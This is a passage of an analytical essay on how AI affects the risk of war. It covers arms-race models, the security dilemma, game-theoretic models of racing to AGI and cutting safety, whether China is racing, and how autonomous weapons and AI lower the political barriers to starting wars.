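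The race settles if ab exceeds kl, meaning that the drags together outweigh the reactions. Suppose a, b, g and h all equal 1, and k and l equal 0.5. Both countries level off at 2 units of arms, where reaction (1) and grievance (1) together match drag (2). If k and l are 1.2 instead, reaction alone exceeds drag and the arsenals grow without limit. If both countries start from zero and time is measured in years, each has about 9 units after five years, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty.

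An arms race that would otherwise stabilize can become unstable if governments overestimate each other's arsenals. If k and l are both 0.8, for example, the race would normally settle. But if each government overestimates the other's arsenal by 50%, it reacts as if its coefficient were 1.2, and both arsenals grow without limit. Such overestimates are likely with military AI because its software is so hard to observe.

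The drag may also be weak. In the race for speed that Scharre fears, the drag terms a and b are close to zero, so even mild reactions make the race unstable.

Richardson's equations have no term for war. When a critic told him that infinite spending sounded more like bankruptcy than war, he replied that no state had ever gone bankrupt from an arms race, and that x stood for threats minus cooperation, with military spending only a rough measure. He thought the dangerous races were those that kept accelerating. But he found that historians mentioned an arms race before only 10 of the 84 wars between 1820 and 1929, which suggests that many wars start without one.

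### The security dilemma

Richardson's coefficients describe how strongly countries react but do not explain why peaceful ones react at all. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known explanation in 1978. A government that wants only safety buys weapons, its neighbour cannot be sure of its motives and buys more, and both end up poorer and no safer. This is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe.

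Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attacking is easier than defending and when others cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Short-range sea drones based on Taiwan are fairly easy to recognize as defensive, because they could sink an invasion fleet but could not occupy Fujian. An AI model that finds software flaws is much harder to classify, because its owner can use the same discovery to repair its own networks or break into someone else's.

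*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) formally models how the balance between attack and defence affects war. In its model, peace is the only outcome when defenders have an extreme advantage, and war is the only outcome when attackers do. Even when states stay at peace, they become worse off as attacking gets easier, because they must spend more on arms to deter each other. If AI favours attackers, it could therefore do harm even without causing a war.

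Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, argued in 2004 that not every arms race is a mistake. A state may be less safe if it holds back when its rival is truly aggressive or could win by striking first. Glaser criticises only build-ups that a well-informed government would have avoided. On this view, Britain's response to the German battleship programme before 1914 looks rational, because Britain imported much of its food by sea. Germany's programme looks more like an error, since it helped push Britain towards France and Russia.

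Glaser's distinction also affects how to read the historical record. If countries arm because they are in real danger, war will often follow an arms race without being caused by it. A build-up, rational or not, gives the rival no legal ground for war, because buying weapons is not an armed attack under the UN Charter.

### How often arms races end in war

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that serious disputes between great powers usually became wars when they followed an arms race and rarely did otherwise. He scored 99 disputes by smoothing each country's military spending figures and multiplying the two growth rates, so that a high score should mean both sides were arming quickly.

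Wallace's critics found serious problems with his study. He had split the two world wars into many pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate war, and these made up most of the wars in his data. His index could also give a high score when only one side was arming, and other researchers could not reproduce it. When Paul Diehl recoded the great-power disputes of 1816 to 1970, most of the effect vanished, and the remaining difference could have been due to chance.

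Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by combining rival measures of arms races with rival lists of disputes. Every combination showed a positive and statistically significant link between arms races and escalation. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made little difference.

| Researcher | Disputes that became wars after an arms race | Disputes that became wars without one |
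|---|---|---|
| Wallace, 1979 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl, 1983 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Sample, 1997, with Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between rival states give a similar result to Sample's. War followed 21% of the confrontations that came after a mutual build-up and 8% of the rest, although the coding of build-ups is still provisional. A dispute therefore seems two or three times as likely to become a war if it follows an arms race, but about three-quarters of the disputes that follow races end without war.

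The harder problem is that countries that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight. Suppose there are 100 disputes between bitter enemies, 80 of them after an arms race, and 200 between milder rivals, 20 of them after a race. A quarter of the disputes between bitter enemies become wars, as do one in twenty of those between milder rivals, whether or not a race came first. War then breaks out in 21% of all disputes with a race and 7% of those without. Arms races cause none of the wars in this example, yet the gap is almost exactly the one researchers have found.

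Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious. Later researchers tried to control for hostility by comparing only states that were already rivals. Arms races are still associated with war in the newer data under that comparison, but this is weak evidence that racing itself does harm, because some rivals are far more hostile than others. Nioutsikos thinks the debate has reached a stalemate and proposes using quantitative data to find periods of mutual build-up, then studying each case for evidence of what the governments wanted.

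Some theorists argue that arms races can keep the peace. Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model in which some build-ups lead to peace and some kinds of disarmament lead to war, depending on whether either side could gain by attacking. The American and Soviet build-ups fit the model reasonably well, since both countries ended up with forces that could survive a first strike. But *Arms Races and War Initiation* criticises the model for relying on doubtful assumptions about what would trigger or deter a nuclear attack. The argument also gives little reason to expect an AI arms race to keep the peace unless AI leaves each side able to retaliate.

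These statistics are hard to apply to the United States and China. They cover only disputes that occurred, so they would miss any that an arms race had deterred. They also measure military spending, which is a poor guide to AI development. The safest conclusion is that a mutual build-up is a warning sign of war and may also be part of the cause.

### Cutting safety to finish first

A race to AGI has a finish line, unlike a race to build more battleships or drones. If the first country to build AGI gains a decisive strategic advantage, coming second may be worth very little, and both countries will be tempted to skip precautions.

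*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this temptation. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the winner. A team does not mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

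Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its chance of success falls to that same level. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses safety of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

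In the model, a team with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 chooses safety of 0.4 and causes a disaster 60% of the time. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%, although neither team's technology has changed. Doubling the lead to 0.4 at the lower enmity raises safety to 0.8. Disaster is therefore less likely when the lead is large and the rivalry is mild, but the United States has a short lead over China and their rivalry is not mild.

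Nobody can convert a lead of a few months into a value of Δ, so these percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team can always trade safety for speed, which may be false when a system must be reliable to be useful. But the central point, that the leader decides how careful to be based on how close its rivals are, does not depend on exact numbers.

Surprisingly, information about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster in the model. If two teams have enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and the risk is zero. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability. It is 42% if both capabilities are public, because a leader who can see that its rival is close cuts corners on safety. At low enmity, making capabilities public can be safer than each team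 knowing only its own, but neither is ever safer than both teams knowing neither capability.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. It finds that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because the firm can then build a lead before its rival responds. This is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's conclusion. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so information can only frighten them, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing and can use information to detect cheating. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think its results might apply to the United States and China. Governments can also change course, so this model seems the better guide to most of the race. Armstrong's might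 be the better guide to the last few weeks before AGI, if anyone recognised them as such.

### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

The usual argument for racing is that if we do not build AGI, they will. This treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. In the RAND Corporation study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when that description is right.

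In the RAND model, two countries each choose between steady development and acceleration. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which stands for risks such as accidents, misuse or war.

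When the rival holds back, accelerating brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the expected gain is 2. The table shows one country's payoffs at a low cost and a high cost.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 3 if c = 1; 1 if c = 3 |
| Accelerate | 7 if c = 1; 5 if c = 3 | 5 if c = 1; 3 if c = 3 |

If the harm from accelerating is small, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, but both end up with 5 when they could have had 6. If the harm is large, a country whose rival holds back does best to hold back too, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country gains nothing by slowing down alone once its rival has caused the danger anyway. Restraint then depends on each country trusting the other to hold back.

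Several changes would alter the result. If the second country could cheaply copy the first, B would approach A and winning would be worth less. Chinese developers' success at distilling American models suggests that this is a real possibility. If haste caused accidents and a public backlash, accelerating might not improve a country's chances. If two reckless projects were much more dangerous than one, holding back could be wise even against a rival that was racing. For that to hold in the example, the second project would have to add more than 2 to the cost.

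Where the basic game is a prisoner's dilemma, restraint also gets harder as the expected date of AGI gets closer. Abraham and colleagues extend the model to many rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait for AGI. In the low-cost case, with a 10% chance of AGI arriving each year, restraint is stable if steady development earns a country just over 0.11 a year more than accelerating would. With a 50% chance, it has to earn over 1 a year more.

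In other models, too, whether rivals race depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone) when the hazard is low. Pacing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is high, and either can occur in between. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game whose players either always choose safety or never do. Mutual recklessness is the only equilibrium when the maximum disaster risk is below about 52%, and mutual safety is the only one when it is above about 92%. The thresholds depend on invented payoffs, but in that game even a 50% risk of disaster is not enough to make mutual safety stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, finds that risks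 that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

In all of these models, the players act on the danger they perceive. Two governments that underestimate the risk will race even if it is high, and a government that takes the risk seriously gains little if its rival does not.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it must be a trust dilemma, the same structure as RAND's high-cost case. In its illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is low because the payoff for racing alone is so small, and advocates of racing deny that it would be.

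Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more cautious in *Against racing to AGI*, and their result is weaker than they seem to want. In their revised payoffs, each country gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing never does worse than holding back and does better whenever the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their case therefore works only if racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, as Katzke and Futerman hold, or if a country can change its rival's behaviour. They rely mainly on the second condition, arguing that American restraint would make China less likely to race.

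### Should the United States race?

The most influential case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage and fears lasting totalitarian rule if China gets it first. He also argues that a "healthy lead" would improve safety, because the United States could use some of that lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

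Advocates of racing can also argue that slowing down may not help alignment much, because researchers learn most by studying the most capable models, and future models may do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present these arguments fairly before rejecting them.

Armstrong's model supports Aschenbrenner's point about leads, but it takes each team's capability as given, so it shows the value of being ahead without showing that a country should rush to get ahead. A lead gained by neglecting safety would defeat its own purpose. The leader also has to use the lead to work on safety when the time comes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the Trump administration would do so, since it has announced its pursuit of global AI dominance but shown little concern for alignment.

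Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise behind racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. If superintelligence would let its owner overpower a nuclear state, China has as much reason to fear an American project as the United States has to fear a Chinese one, and might attack that project preventively. China would have less reason to attack if it did not understand the stakes, if the United States could hide the work, or if China thought it might win. But if China did not understand the stakes, the United States would have no reason to race, and a project that needs huge data centres is unlikely to stay secret. The remaining possibility is a close race, which leaves neither side time to spare for safety. If the United States instead had a lead big enough to give it time for safety, China might be desperate enough to attack.

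This seems the best argument against an all-out race, because it starts from the racers' own premise. It is weaker against someone who expects AI to bring large but limited military gains, since China could tolerate those. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing for superintelligence. But Beijing might not be able to tell the two apart, in which case the security dilemma would return.

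Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing leaves less time to address AI's dangers. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also of little use to a country that will not stop development whatever the tests find. Some dangers would remain even if alignment succeeded, such as misuse by whoever controls the system. Laws and treaties to deal with those dangers take time, and AI research can do little to speed up lawmaking.

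They also doubt that the winner could dominate its rivals. A country with the best AI may not be able to overpower one whose AI is only slightly worse, so a decisive advantage might require a very large lead. Such a lead is hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model's weights or copy its behaviour. An intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly designs better AI, might still open a large gap. They reply that it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own systems, which is a fair warning but does not show that the gap would not open.

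Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of racing into three kinds: the United States could lose, it could provoke a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They think governments should share what they learn about alignment even with rivals, since no country gains if another loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The analogy is good for techniques that only make AI safer but weaker for those that also make it more useful, and much alignment research does both.

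Katzke and Futerman's warning about concentrated power is most relevant to domestic authority. A secret crash programme would leave a few officials or executives in control of a system stronger than any army, with little oversight from Congress. Even if they never used it against their own country, they could use it abroad without asking anyone for approval, so an American victory in the race might make it easier to start wars without proper authority.

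Some analysts would rather plan for several outcomes than try to win or stop the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient and better able to counter an enemy's AI, however fast AI develops. This approach has the advantage of not depending on a correct guess about China's intentions, but China could see some of the countermeasures as threatening.

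### Is China racing to AGI?

American officials and executives often talk about a race with China. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies risks from AI, argues that the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He finds no support for it in Chinese public rhetoric or in the evidence on investment and the concentration of resources.

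Much of the evidence fits his view. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. Abraham and colleagues also note signs that China may care more about adopting AI widely than about reaching the frontier first. Chinese companies still give away many of their best models, which would be an odd way to pursue a decisive advantage. But giving models away can also help a follower win customers, so it does not rule out larger ambitions.

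Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody was in a true race to AGI in 2025, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, which a government set on winning above all else would be unlikely to do. The idea of a race also helps American companies lobby against regulation. But self-interest cannot explain everything those companies say. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of frontier AI, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support.

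There is also evidence that China may be racing to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of AGI, although it can also mean general-purpose AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI and that its main obstacle is the American embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was now a certainty and only a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report on how such talk was spreading in China, but still conclude that the country does not appear bent on racing.

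These statements show that Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim is too strong if it means that nobody important in China wants superintelligence, but they don't show that the Chinese state is racing to build it. Liang and Wu run companies that compete for engineers and investors, and Altman's talk of superintelligence wasn't an American government programme either. The Politburo's sentence came before most of the current policies, which put far more weight on using AI.

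Xi Jinping could secretly decide to try to overtake the United States in AI, and public evidence might not reveal the decision. But a serious attempt would need enormous computing power, and China is short of advanced chips. To have much chance, Beijing would probably have to move chips from competing companies into one or a few projects. It would also have reason to stop its leading developers from publishing their best models and to restrict their researchers' travel. Moving the chips would be stronger evidence of a race, because limits on travel or publication could have other explanations, such as fear of espionage.

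## How AI lowers the price of starting a war

Leaders considering a war weigh what they might gain against the losses their people will blame them for, and the deaths of their own soldiers usually count heavily. If machines do more of the fighting, fewer soldiers die, and leaders can start wars that few parents would be willing to lose a child for. A country under invasion will fight even if its weapons are expensive, so cheap machines make the most difference to wars of choice, many of which lack a just cause or a basis in the UN Charter.

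Suppose a leader values victory at G and expects to win with probability p. The leader also expects to lose D through blame for dead soldiers and K through everything else, such as money, sanctions and enemy retaliation. War looks worthwhile if pG is greater than D + K. If p is 0.8, D is 70 and K is 20, victory has to be worth more than 112.5. If machines cut D to 10, victory only has to be worth more than 37.5, although the war is no more just than before. This reduction matters most against a weak state, where K is small and blame for dead soldiers makes up much of the total. It hardly matters against a nuclear power, because K is so large.

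Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, distinguish the same two cases. When a major power attacks a much weaker country, they expect autonomous weapons to reduce the backlash at home. Between equally matched powers, they expect more small clashes, any of which could escalate. They make the generous assumption that the weapons obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Better engineering therefore cannot solve the problem, which they think gets worse as the weapons improve. Using robots instead of soldiers might reduce the deaths in a given war, but total deaths could still rise if there were enough extra wars.

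The best evidence comes from armed drones, because nobody has yet fought a war with an army of robots. People steer most of these drones remotely, but drones keep their operators out of danger just as autonomous weapons would.

### Do soldiers' deaths hold leaders back?

The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell steeply at first and then more slowly as casualties rose. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in 1993, the United States withdrew from Somalia. Many officials concluded that the public would not tolerate losses.

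The public seems to tolerate casualties better than that. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reviews research which found that support for the Somalia mission had dropped before the battle, and that Americans will accept considerable losses if they expect to win. But many leaders believe that casualties will ruin them politically, and they will find robots attractive even if they are wrong about voters. NATO fought over Kosovo from the air partly because of this belief. *Armed UAV in Conflict Escalation and Inter-State Crisis* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, likewise warns that armed drones may make governments more willing to use force by making it seem less risky.

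### Does the public prefer wars without soldiers?

Walsh and Schulzke used a mock news story about al-Qaeda camps in Yemen to test how the type of force affects public support for an attack. A representative sample of 1,000 Americans read one of three randomly assigned versions, in which the United States planned to attack the camps with drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and rated their support for the plan on a seven-point scale. After adjusting for age, party and similar traits, the odds of giving the strongest support were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones. In a second sample of 1,202 people recruited online, the odds were 35% to 37% lower. Readers expected more American deaths with paratroopers, but about the same chance of success and of civilian deaths, which suggests that the soldiers' safety explained the gap.

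The gap was modest, since many people supported the attack in every version, and the choice of weapon may not have caused it. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) points out that leaders may choose drones for fights that would be especially dangerous for ground troops, so a reader who learns which weapon they chose may imagine a different conflict. In three new experiments, readers learned that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops were used, and support no longer differed between the two.

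Walsh and Schulzke also tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Participants read about an American plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge against militants. Half read that the alternatives to an American attack would probably work, and half that they would probably fail. Support for the attack was 10 to 20% lower in the first group, and the drop was similar for drones, aircraft and ground troops. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that drones do not make Americans more supportive of unnecessary wars.

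The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The alternatives were to drop weapons to the Iraqi troops or to fly in more of them, so every option involved fighting the militants, and readers were only choosing who should do it. Most Americans also already wanted to attack this enemy. The result does show that people still ask whether force is necessary when their own soldiers are safe. They also still care about civilians. In an earlier experiment by Walsh, described in Lawfare, expected civilian deaths seemed to reduce support more than American military deaths did. If AI makes strikes more accurate, it may weaken that restraint too.

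The most important result for AI may be Walsh and Schulzke's finding that support did not differ significantly between drone strikes and strikes by crewed aircraft, presumably because American pilots so rarely die. The United States could already bomb weak countries at little risk to its own people, so drones changed less than their critics feared. But aircraft cannot occupy a port or search a city, and soldiers who do those jobs still die. Ground robots that could do them would remove a much larger political constraint, particularly in a long occupation, when the decline in support that Mueller described usually sets in. Surveys about a single new strike do not measure that effect.

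Public distaste for killer robots probably would not stop governments from building them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from 1 to 7. In every country, the least popular was a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, yet its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89. Support for military AI in general was higher in China and Taiwan than elsewhere. The survey did not measure whether people would be more willing to go to war if machines did the fighting.

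### What happens once machines are fighting

Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, expects that replacing soldiers with machines will make conflict more frequent but less decisive. Wars settle disputes partly by showing each side how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer to get its way. In *Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019), he argues that a battle between machines shows strength but reveals little about willingness to suffer. A government that has lost only robots may not concede the dispute, and may try again. Each side will also look for another way to hurt the other, which increases the temptation to attack civilians. The theory is untested because there have been no robot wars, but its logic is sound wherever the machines are cheap compared with what the two sides are fighting over.

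*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It split 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally. For four teams the aircraft was a Predator drone, and for the other three it was a plane with four people aboard. None of the drone teams proposed military strikes, and one of them agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator". All three of the other teams proposed strikes.

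Seven games is a small sample. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three teams were going to propose strikes anyway, the chance that they would be exactly the three whose crews had died is 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when its pilot had been rescued. Russia's behavior in 2015 is consistent with these results. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October, Russia publicly ignored it. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

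These results do not contradict the casualty argument, because the games began after the aircraft was in the air. Governments may send drones where they would not send people, then react more calmly when they lose them. In a later book, quoted by Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". In another of his wargames, players were also more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. That could mean fewer large wars and more small uses of force, many of them illegal. The restraint was also shown by the side that had lost a drone, and Lin-Greenberg's games do not show how a government would respond if a foreign drone attacked one of its towns.

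### When is an attack not "hostilities"?

American law already contains a version of the casualty argument. The War Powers Resolution does not define "hostilities," so a president who can argue that an operation does not amount to hostilities can continue it past the resolution's 60-day limit.

In 2011 Barack Obama continued military operations in Libya past the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit without approval from Congress. The Justice Department's *Authority to Use Military Force in Libya* (2011) had advised that he could begin the bombing without Congress, using much the same test that the department later applied to Syria. When the 60 days ran out on 20 May, NATO was still bombing and American drones were still firing missiles. In June Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the campaign did not amount to hostilities. Reason's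 *Obama's Koh-Dependent Defense of His Nonwar* lists his four grounds: there were no ground troops, Americans had not died and were in little danger, the risk of escalation was small, and the military means were limited.

In written answers to Senator Richard Lugar, *Questions for the Record*, Koh (2011) traced his definition to one that the State Department had given Congress in 1975. But the Pentagon's general counsel disagreed with him, as did the acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which presidents very rarely overrule, according to Truthout's *Two Top Lawyers Lost to Obama in Libya War Policy Debate*. Government lawyers also discussed grounding the armed drones after 20 May to strengthen their case, according to a news report reproduced in Infowarrior's *War Powers Act Does Not Apply to Libya, Obama Argues*. At least some of them evidently thought that missiles fired by remote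 control could count as hostilities.

The Trump administration took the argument further in 2025. That September, American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were smuggling drugs. By 1 November, the strikes had killed more than 60 people and the 60-day limit was approaching. The Washington Post reported that day that T. Elliot Gaiser, head of the Office of Legal Counsel, had told members of Congress that the limit did not apply. Officials explained that drones launched from ships were carrying out most of the strikes, from too far away for anyone on the boats to endanger Americans.

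Koh relied on four conditions together, while the boat argument relies almost entirely on the safety of American forces. That argument has some merit, because Congress passed the War Powers Resolution after Vietnam to stop presidents from trapping soldiers in wars nobody had voted for. But the resolution's stated purpose is to ensure that Congress and the president decide together, which matters just as much when the soldiers stay at home. On the administration's reading, a robot force could kill thousands of foreigners without starting the resolution's clock, as long as its victims could not shoot back. The law would restrain presidents least when they attacked the weakest opponents, which is when, according to the casualty argument, they would be most tempted to use force.

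The argument can remove only the resolution's time limit. The tests of the Constitution and the UN Charter still apply, and Koh himself said the meaning of "hostilities" is a separate question from whether an armed conflict exists under international law.

### Would China's leaders feel the same pull?

The casualty argument might seem to apply mainly to democracies. Xi Jinping does not have to win a competitive national election, and Chinese censors can suppress bad news. Deng Xiaoping stayed in power after China lost thousands of soldiers in its 1979 invasion of Vietnam.

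China allowed most urban families only one child from about 1980 to 2015, and many of today's soldiers have no siblings. Parents who lose an only child may also lose their main support in old age. The American strategist Edward Luttwak has argued that smaller families make societies less willing to accept deaths in war. The Chinese government behaves as if this worries it. After a fight with Indian troops in the Himalayas in June 2020, it waited eight months to announce that four of its soldiers had died, then jailed a blogger who had questioned the number. The delay and the jailing could reflect fear of grieving families or just a habit of secrecy. There is much less evidence about Chinese opinion on war deaths than about American opinion.

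If Chinese leaders fear casualties, replacing troops with machines would help them most in small operations, such as harassing Philippine ships or seizing a lightly defended island. It would help less with an invasion of Taiwan. China would probably still need large numbers of troops to occupy Taiwan, and a failed invasion would threaten Xi more than heavy casualties would.

### Costs that machines leave in place

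A war between the United States and China would be ruinous even if robots fought the first battles. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and both would lose trade worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Losing ships, bases and satellites would also hurt them even if no one died. In the arithmetic above, K would be far larger than D. The casualty argument is therefore little reason to expect a deliberate great-power war, but it is some reason to expect more drone clashes between the two.

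Weaker enemies that cannot kill the attacker's soldiers may retaliate through terrorism or assassination, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn. A leader who foresaw this might hold back. But such retaliation is slow and uncertain, and voters may blame the terrorists for it more than the leader who started the war. The threat of it would probably deter a leader less than the prospect of losing soldiers in the first week.

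The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci accepts that drones may make war easier but doubts that fewer casualties are the main reason. *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* points instead to the details of domestic and international politics under Obama. Drones also make force convenient in other ways. Walsh and Schulzke note that they need fewer large bases abroad, and so fewer allies who want something in return. If Di Nucci is right, experiments about soldiers' deaths have tested the wrong explanation, and the small effects they found are less reassuring than they look.

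The most serious objection is that force that risks fewer soldiers' lives can also serve good causes. In 1994, a few months after the Mogadishu battle, the United States stayed out of Rwanda while militias killed at least half a million people. An intervention would have had an overwhelming just cause, but fear of casualties helped to prevent it. Ground robots might have made it politically possible. Machines could also make American promises to defend other countries more believable. During a confrontation over Taiwan in 1996, a Chinese official told the Americans, "We've watched you in Somalia, Haiti, and Bosnia, you don't have the will."

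Making war easier to start leads to more wars, both legitimate and illegitimate, and the balance depends on who decides to fight them. Public opinion offers some protection against illegitimate wars. In another of Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, Americans were about as willing to attack to stop genocide as to fight terrorists, and less willing to attack a state that was disrupting oil shipments. But governments rarely gain much from stopping a massacre, and many that could have sent troops safely enough have chosen not to. Making war easier is more likely to change the decision when leaders already want something for themselves.

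### How rivalry pays for the machines

Pete Hegseth can ask Congress for $50 billion for drones and robots because of China, and the PLA can justify its own drones by pointing to the United States. Few governments would spend that much to raid small countries, but once they have the machines, the purchase price is no longer a reason not to use them elsewhere. The maker of the Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet designed to fly beside fighters, says it can build several hundred a year for $2 million to $5 million each, according to Simmons-Edler and colleagues. A president could lose a dozen in a minor war for less than the price of one modern crewed fighter.

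There are limits to how much AI makes wars easier to start. Many of the drones that American planners want for the Taiwan Strait have short ranges and would be of little use elsewhere unless ships carried them. Commanders who expect to fight China may also resist sending their best drones to other wars, because any lost there would be unavailable against China. Mass production weakens this restraint, since commanders have little reason to save drones that a factory can replace in a week.

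Rivalry can also make a small war look more valuable. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both used force in countries that mattered to them mainly because the other side might gain a foothold there. A port, a mine or a friendly government could become important for the same reason in a contest over chips and AI. Leaders would then expect to gain more from attacking a weak state, and the weapons they had acquired because of the rivalry would reduce the losses they expected.

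## How AI removes people who could refuse to take part

Replacing soldiers with machines saves soldiers' lives but also leaves fewer people who could refuse to fight. A war needs pilots and gunners, analysts who find targets, lawyers who approve strikes, officials who release the money and companies that supply the equipment. Any of them can refuse, resign, work slowly or talk to a journalist, but AI can do more and more of their work. Military lawyers normally assess whether attacks on particular targets would be legal. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Pentagon reportedly used AI to make such assessments, according to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026).

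Suppose a plan for an illegal war has to pass through ten offices, and each has a 5% chance of blocking it. The plan has about a 60% chance of getting through. If AI takes over the work of seven offices and never objects, that chance rises to about 86%. These figures assume that the offices act independently, which real offices do not. One resignation may encourage others, and a determined leader can route the work around an official who objects.

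Leaders can also remove objectors without AI. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. But he then had to appoint other lawyers, who might also object. AI would make the most difference where so many people are reluctant that a leader cannot find enough willing replacements.

### AI that obeys one person

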